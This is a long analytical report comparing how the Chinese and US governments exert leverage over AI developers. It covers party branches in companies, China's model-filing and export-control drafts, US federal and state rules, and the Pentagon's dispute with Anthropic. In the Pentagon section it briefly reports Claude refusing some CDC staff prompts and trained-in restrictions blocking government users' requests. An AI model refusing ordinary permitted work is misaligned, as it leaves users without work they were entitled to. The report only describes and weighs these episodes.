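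Only about 2 percent of listed private companies had promised in their charters that the board would consult the party before making decisions. Private companies were more likely to add party clauses if a director or the chief executive had held a government or party post of some rank. Lin and Milhaupt conclude that most companies that added them were signalling loyalty without giving the party a role in their decisions. A charter only records what a company has promised, though, and a board can consult the party without a clause requiring it.

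The symbolic clauses have since become common. In December 2019 the party, in a joint opinion with the cabinet, first called on private companies to set up party committees. By 2022 almost half of listed private companies mentioned party organisations in their charters, and about four-fifths of those used standard wording based on the Company Law. Another official opinion in 2025, summarised in SinoInsider's *Analyzing the CCP’s strategy and goals behind ‘modernizing’ Chinese enterprises* (2025), still gives party committees decision-making powers in state-owned companies, but in private ones it calls for ways for the party organisation and management to communicate.

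### How many companies have one

At the end of 1999, only 1.5 percent of China's private companies had a party branch. According to the party's statistics, 73 percent of non-state companies, or 1.88 million, had one in 2017. But the official business federation put the share at 48 percent of private companies in 2018. Asia Times suggests that the party's figure may include companies covered by a joint branch, and adds that most companies without a branch have fewer than three party members.

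Thomas, writing for the research group MacroPolo, found that the campaign had gone much further in large Chinese companies than in small or foreign ones. Ma checked the websites of the 100 leading internet companies of 2020, along with news reports, and found branches in 76 of the 89 private ones, including all those in the top 30 and eight of the nine ranked 91st to 100th. Most of the 76 had set up their first branch in 2013 or later, after Xi Jinping came to power. The type of business also mattered, as few of the 13 private companies with no public sign of a branch were content providers.

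### Whether branches change decisions

The best causal evidence concerns employee benefits. Long and Yang (2022), in *CCP committees, worker benefits and firm performance*, used a 2006 national survey of private companies and the rule that a company with three party members must have a party branch. Companies with two and three members are probably similar apart from this rule, so a jump in an outcome at the threshold can be attributed to the party organisation. Long and Yang found that party organisations improved pensions, unemployment insurance and workplace safety.

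This shows that a branch can change what a company spends money on, at least where the law protects workers poorly. But the method is most informative about companies close to the threshold, which tend to be small, and the survey predates Xi's leadership. Pensions are also easy for a branch to ask for, since its members are employees too. A founder might accept better pensions and still refuse advice about products.

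Ma argues that branches have gained influence over appointments since 2012, and cites the online gaming company 37 Interactive Entertainment, where 46 percent of senior managers were party members. That figure is weak evidence, because the party recruits ambitious graduates and companies promote them, so the share would be much the same if the branch had never recommended anyone.

Little of this research concerns AI developers. Baidu and Alibaba, which train their own models, have had branches since 2005 and 2000, but four of the five leading AI start-ups did not exist when the 2020 ranking came out. The rule almost certainly covers them, since it applies to any company with three party members and the party has about 100 million. Local officials also press hardest for branches in companies that produce text for the public, as chatbot developers do. Foreign revenue may reduce the pressure.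 Kunlun Tech, a gaming company that has since released its own Skywork AI models, earned 70 percent of its revenue abroad, and Ma found no public trace of a branch at the company. None of this evidence shows whether a party secretary has ever influenced a training run or the release of a model.

### Three readings and a crisis

Some analysts see party branches as a way for the party to command companies. Johnson, in *The CCP Absorbs China's Private Sector*, describes a campaign since 2021 to restore the party's political authority over the economy, and China Observers argues that branches, golden shares and pressure cast doubt on the independence of China's technology companies. This view fits the wider idea of party-state capitalism. Pearson and colleagues report that many owners fear branches will interfere in management.

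Others emphasise the benefits to companies. Companies with branches can find it easier to borrow from banks, and their founders have a better chance of joining China's legislatures and political advisory bodies. The security software company 360 set up a branch in 2011. The company's head, Zhou Hongyi, who is not a Communist Party member, joined the national advisory body in 2018 and in 2022 used it to propose that cities build digital security services, which 360 sells. Ma thinks that both sides gain but that the party gains more, because it can start, change or end the arrangement.

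A third reading is that most branches are a formality. They hold meetings and the company mentions them in its annual report, but they don't change how it does business. This is probably true of most small companies, and the charter evidence suggests it is true of many large ones too.

The interpretations differ most in what they predict would happen in a crisis. Suppose Beijing wanted to stop a developer from publishing a model's weights that evening. If the party uses the branch to give orders, the branch secretary would already have warned the local party, and party members on the release team would refuse to go ahead. If the branch mainly serves the company, the founder would learn of the objection early and use the secretary's contacts to argue for the release. If the branch is a formality, an official would telephone the founder directly.

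The campaign against technology companies is the nearest thing to a test of whether party branches protect companies or help the state control them. Alibaba had one of the oldest branches in the industry, and its founder, Jack Ma, was a party member. Regulators still halted the share sale of its affiliate Ant in 2020 and fined Alibaba about 18.2 billion yuan in 2021. This is evidence against the idea that a branch protects a company when the party's core interests are at stake. The state did not need the branch either, because regulators could do all of this from outside the company.

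A party branch would matter more in a war or major security emergency if Beijing needed help from inside the company, for instance to find out what a model could do or to keep engineers working on a military project. The journalist Richard McGregor, whom Ma cites, listed serving as a "sleeper cell to be activated in a crisis" among a branch's uses. The branch would give Beijing a list of employees under party discipline and a secretary who knows the company. Much would depend on whether that secretary feared the party more than the founder who pays their salary. A founder who already fears prison would probably obey without a branch, so the branch would mainly add information and speed. It would matter most if the founder hesitated or tried to hide something.

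### Whether the United States has anything similar

The United States has no counterpart to these party organisations. Neither main party has a legal right to organise inside companies, and employers do not have to provide a room for Republican or Democratic employees to meet.

The closest American parallel to a party secretary may be the security officer whom a company must appoint if it does classified work for the government. The officer is a company employee but must report certain matters to the government, such as suspicious contacts with foreigners or changes in ownership. However, these duties concern protecting secrets, and the company can end them by giving up classified work. The officer has no say over what a chatbot tells the public. Security clearances do give the government leverage over individuals, since losing one can end a career in defence work.

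Former officials on American company boards are a looser parallel to party organisations. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Like a well-connected party secretary, a director with his background brings contacts and an understanding of what the government wants, but he owes a legal duty to the company and has no duty to report to his former agency. Ma compares party-building with the "revolving door" between the Pentagon and arms makers that the sociologist C. Wright Mills described in the 1950s. The comparison fits the view that companies use party branches to win favour, because people move through the revolving door in both directions.

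In June 2025, the US Army commissioned four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels, including Meta's chief technology officer and OpenAI's then product chief. They took a military oath while still working in the industry, but their task was to advise the Army, and the commission gave them no authority over their employers.

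## What the standing rules require of AI developers

A Chinese company must clear a chatbot with the internet regulator before offering it to the public, regardless of who owns the company or whether it has a party branch. An American company can usually release a new model without official permission, provided it meets some publishing and reporting requirements. This difference partly supports the conclusion that Beijing has more control.

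The two governments have similar concerns about AI. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese government and company documents in their original languages. They found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. They also cite an earlier finding by Giardini and Fritz that American rules tend to prohibit particular practices, while China requires licences for certain AI systems.

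### Filing a model in China

Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms can sway public opinion or mobilise people have had to file a description of what the algorithm does, and their own assessment of its risks, with China's internet regulator, the CAC. They have ten working days after launch to file, so the algorithm registry mainly gives officials a record of what is already running.

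The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, moved the check to before launch. A company that wants to offer such a service to the mainland public, and whose service could influence opinion, must carry out a security assessment and file it. The provincial office of the CAC examines the material first and passes it to Beijing. A technical standard governs what the company has to test. The October 2023 draft, as Newsio's *China sets stricter rules for training generative AI models* (2023) reported, recommended a security evaluation of training content and set a limit of 5 percent for unlawful and harmful material. Like the draft, the final version, published in February 2024, sets pass marks for the model's answers:

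- At least 90 percent of a sample of 1,000 answers must be acceptable.
- The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions on a list it should not answer.
- It may refuse no more than 5 percent of the questions on a list it should answer, which stops a company from passing by blocking every political subject.

Officials also run their own tests. In July 2024 the Financial Times described reviews at ByteDance, Alibaba and Moonshot. An employee of another AI company, in Hangzhou, said the company initially failed and was given no clear explanation, and that the process took months.

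Baidu's experience shows that the veto has some force. The company presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August, when the first group of companies received approval. The CAC had cleared 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024 and more than 600 by November 2025. The filing now looks slow but routine for most applicants. However, the CAC does not publish refusals, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate, and they cannot count the products that companies never submitted.

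Duties continue after release. Since September 2025, services in China have had to put a visible label on AI-generated text, images, audio and video and a hidden one in the file's metadata, and platforms have had to check for both.

The 2023 measures do not apply to a company that develops a model but doesn't offer it to the public in mainland China. A developer can therefore train any model, use it internally and sell access to it abroad without filing anything under the measures.

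### How the export proposal took shape

In 2026, China's commerce ministry was most concerned about the gap in the rules on foreign access to AI models. In June and early July it led meetings with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). They discussed limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, including unreleased ones and those that anyone could download. Officials also suggested treating leaks of AI technology as national security offences and restricting who could fund start-ups. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed tiered rules that would require a simple filing for basic open-source tools and ban publication of the most sensitive models.

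Later in July, the Financial Times reported that the ministry was consulting chip companies too. The proposals under discussion also covered training data and chip designs, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026).

Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China* explains that Chinese law sorts technologies into three groups for export. Companies may not export prohibited technologies, need the commerce ministry's approval to export restricted ones, and only have to register contracts for the rest. A catalogue lists the prohibited and restricted technologies, and the ministry has revised it several times since 2001. The July 2025 revision, translated in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), added methods for making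 lithium-ion batteries.

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's list of export bans and restrictions (商务部, 2026). Of these, 23 are in AI and the rest are in biomedicine and solar power. The proposal would ban the export of 14 of the 40 and restrict the export of the other 26 (China Daily, *Draft revision aims to better streamline tech exports*, 2026). The public could comment until 15 November, so the list was still a draft until at least then.

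The fullest explanation of the AI items is *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. It says the draft would prohibit exports of any model trained on "core data" and restrict exports of those trained on "important data", whatever the model's size. Chinese data law treats core data as the more sensitive of the two categories. Companies would need a licence to export AI agents above a certain performance level, and could not export them at all if they were built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. The list also includes some chip technology, such as designs for AI chips with stacked layers, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026).

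The draft also sets thresholds for large models, including more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training, more than 2 trillion parameters, and a capability among the world's ten best. 玉渊谭天 says these spare companies from guesswork. That is fair for the first two, but a model's rank depends on which tests officials use and what competitors have released. The data rule has a different weakness, because officials would mostly have to rely on the company's own account of what it trained on.

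### Access and transfer

Much of the draft's effect on AI companies depends on the difference between letting foreigners use a model and giving them its weights. When a customer uses a model through an API (application programming interface), the customer's software sends requests to the developer's servers, and the weights stay there. The commerce ministry's spokesperson said the test was whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside it.

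| How a Chinese company offers a restricted model abroad | Treatment under the October 2026 draft |
|---|---|
| Foreign users reach it through an API, a website or an app | Not a technology export |
| A lightweight version runs on the user's own device | Not a technology export |
| The company runs it on its own cloud abroad | An export, but an automatic licence may apply |
| A foreign customer runs it on its own servers | An export that needs a licence |
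| The company publishes the weights of a new model | An export, but an automatic licence applies |
| The technology is already public | Outside the controls |

The ministry says automatic licences should let a company export almost as soon as it files.

This line protects the technology better than it prevents misuse. The ministry's spokesperson justified the controls partly by saying that hostile groups could use AI to attack government systems. But a foreign hacker with an API account gets much the same help from a model as one with a copy, unless the developer notices and closes the account. Washington's June 2026 order on Anthropic's best models, by contrast, covered foreign nationals' use of the models, including through Anthropic's service. An earlier American plan, published by the Commerce Department in January 2025, was closer to the Chinese one. It set out controls on exports of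 advanced chips and of the weights of some closed models, also with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The plan applied different rules to different countries, and the Trump administration dropped it that May.

### The registration duty

Although the list was a draft, one duty took effect the day the ministries published it. Until the final catalogue comes into force, a company must register with the commerce ministry before it exports any listed technology, and exports already under way must be registered too. Companies have to judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. The duty applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology to a foreigner, when it licenses the technology for use abroad, when a foreigner takes over the company that owns it, or in any other case the ministry announces. The takeover rule could cover deals like Meta's purchase of the start-up Manus,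 which Beijing ordered Meta to unwind in April.

Companies in China had to obey a draft, and the U.S. Commerce Department also often puts export rules into force before taking public comments.

On 22 October, 玉渊谭天 reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, and had then released models openly and licensed them abroad. The next day, AsiaOne called this state approval in *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026), which is probably too strong a term. The announcement requires a company to enter the parties, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected price, but sets no test for the model to pass. The form also suits a sale better than an open release, which has no single recipient or country. Still, the ministry can see who is exporting what, sometimes in advance. MiniMax's registration covers some models it has not yet released, according to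 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026).

Some in the industry welcomed the rule. A brokerage analyst told 财联社 that foreign customers had hesitated to adopt Chinese models because they were unsure whether it was legally safe. The founder of a start-up that sells to businesses abroad said smaller companies had been judging the limits for themselves and erring on the side of caution. If they are right, the registration could increase exports. But the analyst and 玉渊谭天 both commented in the first week, and 玉渊谭天, as a state-linked account, has good reason to make a new control sound painless.

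The companies also seem to have influenced the rules. Two lawyers who took part in the discussions, Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, told 玉渊谭天 that the AI items kept changing after the first draft and that many of the companies' requests made it into the published text. In the summer, officials had discussed limits on open models. By October, a developer publishing a restricted model qualified for an automatic licence, and 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) mentions this concession in its summary. Officials may never have intended stricter limits, since Beijing likes the foreign influence that open models bring. Even so, the episode looks more like bargaining than the party simply issuing instructions.

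### American rules

Federal law has no general counterpart to the Chinese filing. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest. It required companies that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to tell the Commerce Department about the training and share the results of their safety tests. Because the requirement came from an executive order, President Trump could revoke it without Congress, and he did so on his first day back in office in January 2025. Siddiqui and colleagues had already finished their comparison, in which the order was a central document, and had to add a note about the revocation.

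The remaining federal oversight is mostly voluntary. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the government's AI testing centre, now called CAISI, examine their models before and after release. The centre cannot make a company sign such an agreement. It can download and test open Chinese models without one, so American officials can sometimes examine DeepSeek's weights more freely than OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

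The binding duties come from the states, above all from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must:

- publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it
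- publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it
- tell the state's emergency office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger
- send that office summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in using models internally

The law also protects employees who report dangers. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for each violation, a trivial sum for OpenAI or Google. The company writes its own standard, and the state can punish it for breaking that standard or lying about it, but no official approves the plan or the model. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. It is due to take effect in January 2027 and gives companies 72 hours to report incidents.

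The Trump administration wants fewer state AI laws. In a December 2025 executive order, President Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states whose laws his administration considers too burdensome. The order cannot repeal a state law by itself.

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed much stronger federal rules in an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants Congress to require risk assessments and outside testing of frontier developers, and to place evaluators inside their offices. The government could block training runs it judged too risky. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

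David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December, meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, for instance by backing rules too expensive for new competitors to follow. Anthropic could easily pay for evaluators and audits, while a start-up approaching the frontier would find it harder. But Amodei's proposals are aimed at frontier labs, and any company that can train at that level already spends far more on computing than it would on compliance. A waiting period would also slow Anthropic itself. Sacks's objection is stronger against the details, such as who chooses the evaluators and where the threshold falls, than against the idea of binding rules.

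### What prior approval gives Beijing

The filing system gives the Chinese government information and control that the US government lacks. Before a chatbot reaches the Chinese public, officials know it exists, have seen how the company tested it and can hold it back without a judge's approval. They also strongly influence what it will say about politics.

Chinese regulators' published powers over training are much weaker. Biden's order required a company to report a large training run, and California's law covers models that a company uses only internally. China's filing rules do neither. Amodei's proposals, if they became law, would let the US government stop a training run. Nothing in the Chinese filing measures or the October draft allows that. A Chinese official who wanted to stop a run could summon the founder or use some other power, and the founder would probably comply, but that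 control would come from the state's general power over companies, and the filing would add little to it.

The veto also stops working once a company has published a model's weights and others have downloaded them. Beijing can therefore stop an open model only before publication, and the October draft mostly gives up that chance by offering automatic licences.

Using it might not achieve much either. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how long different groups take to find a substitute when a developer withholds a model. It assumes constant rates of 0.95 per year for well-resourced adversaries and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, which give average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Whenever the adversaries' rate is higher, withholding leaves them with more access over time than the defenders have. Commey finds that withholding can still be the better policy if a release would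 enable many more casual attackers or cause irreversible damage.

Applied to Chinese exports, the model suggests that the American government and large American companies would lose little if Beijing kept an AI model at home, because they have better ones. Users who cannot pay for American models or get access to them would wait longest, and many of them are in the developing countries that the commerce ministry says it wants to help. Beijing would gain more by withholding a training method or chip design that the Americans had not yet found. It would have to act before anyone published it, which the drafters accepted by leaving out technology that is already public.

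## Government contracts as a source of leverage

Government contracts bind only the companies that sign them, whereas China's filing rules and California's safety law apply to developers whether or not they sell to the government. Contracts therefore give a government leverage over AI developers only if the developers would be reluctant to lose them. In June and July 2025, the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. By March 2026, it had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk because the company would not drop two restrictions from its terms of use.

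### How a buyer gets a hold on a supplier

Contracts give the government less financial leverage over AI companies than over most defence contractors. A shipyard that depends on naval orders has no other customers to turn to. Bowne points out that federal money drove earlier military technologies, whereas commercial companies pay for most AI and aim it at civilian customers. Some government deals bring AI companies almost no revenue. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed to supply Claude, its AI model, to all three branches of the federal government for a nominal $1, and OpenAI made a similar offer the same month.

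The terms of use in a government AI contract can matter more than the price. Like any large buyer, the government sets conditions, but the developer usually sets some too, because it licenses its model rather than selling it outright. Each side's terms limit the other, and the contract determines who decides what the model may do.

The government also controls access to classified work. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting before the Pentagon cleared it to handle Top Secret material, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Clearance gives a company an advantage over rivals that lack it, and the company could lose that advantage if it falls out with the government.

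Excluding a supplier can affect more of its business than ending its contract. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in its lawsuit against the Pentagon, lists the government's ordinary tools. Officials can end a contract whenever that suits the government, refuse new awards to a supplier they judge irresponsible, and in extreme cases bar it from federal contracts after hearing its objections. These tools reduce a company's own sales to the government. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 also lets the head of an agency forbid the agency's other contractors to use a supplier's product in their work for the agency, which can reduce the supplier's sales to them too. Congress passed the act with the Russian software company Kaspersky and the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE in mind. Anthropic knew of only one earlier public use of it, against a Swiss company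 with Russian backing.

### Two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used versions that Anthropic made for national security work. Their terms were looser than the commercial ones and allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. But they always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon could choose a target and attack it without a human decision. Anthropic could not enforce either ban by technical means, because it could not see how the military used the model and could not switch it off.

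In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses", and Anthropic dropped all but two. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The order appeared under a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism".

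Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks. He wrote that Claude was not reliable enough to be trusted with lethal decisions and that a mistake could be grave. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate what AI makes possible in surveillance, so a "lawful" use might still be one Congress would never have approved. Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

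The Pentagon argued that officials who answer to voters should decide how the military uses its tools, within the law. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company for an exception to its bans. This is a serious objection because no commander wants to wait for a vendor's permission in the middle of an operation. Officials also cited the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude had refused some staff prompts in 2025. The agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

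A third episode damaged trust more. An Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in a sensitive military operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the question made officials doubt whether the software would keep working, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use.

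The two sides may have disagreed less about the uses of AI than their dispute suggests. A Pentagon spokesman said publicly in February that the department wanted neither mass surveillance nor weapons without human involvement. If so, they were arguing mostly about who would decide in future cases, and neither side would give up that power. A promise to obey the law also protects less than a contractual ban, because the government can change the law or how it interprets it.

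### The deadline and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services. These threats conflicted, because the first treated Claude as a danger to the military while the second treated it as essential.

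Amodei refused on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then went further in a post, forbidding any company that does business with the military to have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal notice reached the company on 4 March. That morning, Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Within days the Pentagon gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and cancelled the contract worth up to $200 million.

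Hegseth had used two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge his measures in two different courts. These measures affected very different numbers of customers.

| Measure | Whom it affected | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | Every federal agency | A California judge blocked it in August |
| Hegseth's post, 27 February | Every military contractor, including in its private business | The same judge blocked it |
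| Designation under an older procurement law | Suppliers of the military's national security systems | The same judge struck it down |
| Designation under the 2018 act | The Pentagon, and contractors in their Pentagon work | An appeals court upheld it in September |

The California judge found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. The ruling did not restore Anthropic's lost Pentagon business, because the designation under the 2018 act stayed in force.

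### The ruling of 25 September

Congress gave the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, the sole power to review decisions under the 2018 act. In April a three-judge panel refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The panel weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military purchases in wartime, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the same panel upheld the designation by two votes to one.

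The D.C. Circuit's decision in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) depended on the meaning of "manipulate". The act defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that somebody will sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" it, in order to disrupt it or deny its use. Anthropic argued that Congress meant hostile acts, and that a real saboteur would have signed the Pentagon's terms and then worked in secret. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, gave "manipulate" its plain meaning of skilfully controlling something. He wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well, but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

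The majority also answered Anthropic's best factual point, which was that it cannot reach a model once the military has installed it. The military will want new versions, and Anthropic shapes each one in training. The Pentagon, Katsas wrote, "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". This is a better argument than the one in Michael's original memorandum, which warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later backed away from the idea that the company had such access. But the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test every new version before the military uses it, and those tests would probably catch a new refusal on common military tasks. They are less likely to catch a refusal in a rare situation that nobody thought to try.

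Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, a George H. W. Bush appointee, dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of the words before it and took the whole list to describe deliberate and deceptive subversion, so the act would not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. Congress put "maliciously" before only one verb, which weighs against her reading because it suggests that the others do not require malice. But if they do not, "otherwise manipulate" covers so much that the rest of the list hardly matters.

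Henderson's practical objection seems stronger. Many software licences limit what a customer may do, and under the majority's reading a supplier that enforces such a limit may be a security risk. The company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. The act also requires the Secretary to find that no less intrusive measure would do, but the majority applied this requirement lightly, accepting that Hegseth could make "a clean break" without examining each contractor's use of Claude.

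Anthropic also lost on its other claims. The Pentagon, claiming urgency, had given the company no chance to respond before the decision. But it sent Anthropic its supporting material on 19 March, considered the company's reply and rejected it on 3 June. The majority held that any earlier error had done no harm. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company campaigns for AI regulation.

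On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Its petition, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) summarises, makes four arguments:

- The ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without any sign of bad motive.
- The Secretary skipped the notice that Congress required, and offered one sentence about urgency as the reason.
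- An American company received less protection than the courts have given to suspected foreign terrorist organisations.
- Hegseth's own posts, which attacked the company's "ideology", show that the Secretary meant to punish its speech.

The court had not announced a decision by mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, but the panel's split and the conflict with the California judgment give the other judges further reasons to rehear the case.

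### What the exclusion cost

The contract itself was a small part of Anthropic's revenue. Spread over its two years, it was worth at most $100 million a year. Anthropic and OpenAI together take in roughly $100 billion a year, and even if Anthropic's share were only a third of that, the contract would be 0.3 percent of its revenue, or about one day's sales. A company can refuse a customer of that size with little financial loss.

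Anthropic could lose more revenue from other contractors than from its own Pentagon contract. Suppose an engineering company spends $5 million a year on Claude and does a tenth of its work for the Pentagon. The designation covers only that tenth, since contractors may still use Claude for other work, as the trade publication MeriTalk reported in April. But the company would have to keep two sets of tools, move staff between them and be ready to prove that no Claude output was used in a military project. Dropping Claude altogether may be simpler, and *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, a Law360 article by lawyers at Blank Rome, advises contractors to consider it. If twenty such companies dropped Claude, Anthropic would lose $100 million a year, the most that the Pentagon contract could have paid in a year. More than 100,000 companies work in the American defence supply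 chain.

Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. By September it said the label had already cost it billions, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). By comparison, the contract's full value was $200 million. The loss figures are the company's own, and it had a strong reason to stress the damage in court. Outsiders also cannot easily tell which customers left because of the label and which left because they preferred a rival's product.

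Hegseth's post would have done far more damage if it had remained in effect. Google and Amazon each own at least a tenth of Anthropic, supply much of its computing power and sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Taken literally, the post required them to choose between Anthropic and the military. The California judge found no law that allowed such an order, but for a while every company in that position was unsure whether it would have to choose.

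### What the pressure achieved

The Pentagon had some success in controlling Anthropic before it made any threats, if control means getting a company to do what it would not otherwise have done. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions in the autumn, during ordinary bargaining over a contract. The deadline, the posts and the designation that followed won no further concessions.

They may have worked better on other developers. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. It said that it too ruled out mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but it accepted the "all lawful" wording and relied on existing law and its own safeguards around the model. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei dismissed those safeguards as "safety theater". Amodei runs a rival company, but some OpenAI and Google employees took Anthropic's side in court. Hegseth's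 January memorandum covered every Pentagon contract for AI services, so any other developer that wanted new work there faced the same clause.

Competition let the Pentagon turn to another supplier, an advantage often cited by people who think a market economy serves a government better. But the switch was slow and difficult. The military relied on Claude in its war with Iran, mainly through Maven, a targeting system made by the data company Palantir, according to the Washington Examiner's *Judge blocks Pentagon’s punitive measures against ‘supply chain risk’ Anthropic*. Hegseth's order itself required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. Anthropic's lawyers made good use of this requirement, since it is hard to argue that a product is an urgent danger while still using it in a war.

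*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the Pentagon's underlying demand. Thayer works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, and supported the government in court. Thayer argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a vendor the military depends on should not reserve control over lawful uses. That is a reasonable rule for choosing suppliers, and Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to buy elsewhere, but the rule does not explain why the Pentagon also had to bar Claude from its other contractors' work.

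CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that ordinary licensing terms may now expose technology companies to the same treatment. Some developers will sign whatever the Pentagon asks. Others may decide never to bid, because a customer that provides less than 1 percent of their sales is not worth the risk to the rest. The Pentagon would then have fewer but more obedient suppliers.

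### Who sells AI to the Chinese state

China's military publishes many of its purchases, though not the secret ones. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology collected 2,857 AI-related award notices that the military published in 2023 and 2024. State-owned defence groups and state research institutes were still the leading suppliers, but many of the winners were private companies founded after 2010 that declared no state owner. The centre's earlier study of 343 AI contracts from 2020 found that most suppliers were private. The Chinese military can therefore choose among competing suppliers, as the Pentagon can, and drop an uncooperative one just as easily.

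Chinese government bodies can use models from DeepSeek, the country's best-known AI developer, without buying from the company, because anyone can download them. After DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, city governments, state-owned companies and military hospitals began using it within weeks. Shenzhen's Futian district used 70 "AI employees" built on it for office tasks, and the three state phone companies offered it on their clouds. In June 2025, an American official told reporters that DeepSeek's name appeared more than 150 times in the purchasing records of the Chinese military and defence industry. These mentions do not show that DeepSeek sold anything, since a contractor can install its models for a military buyer without asking the company.

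Publishing a model's weights removes most of the leverage on both sides, because the state can use the model without a contract. It then has no contract to threaten to cancel, and the developer has no way to refuse it as a customer. DeepSeek's licences for its 2023 and 2024 models banned military use. Like Anthropic's ban, this was only a written term, but DeepSeek would have had to enforce it against the Chinese army in a Chinese court. DeepSeek released R1 under a standard open licence that has no such clause.

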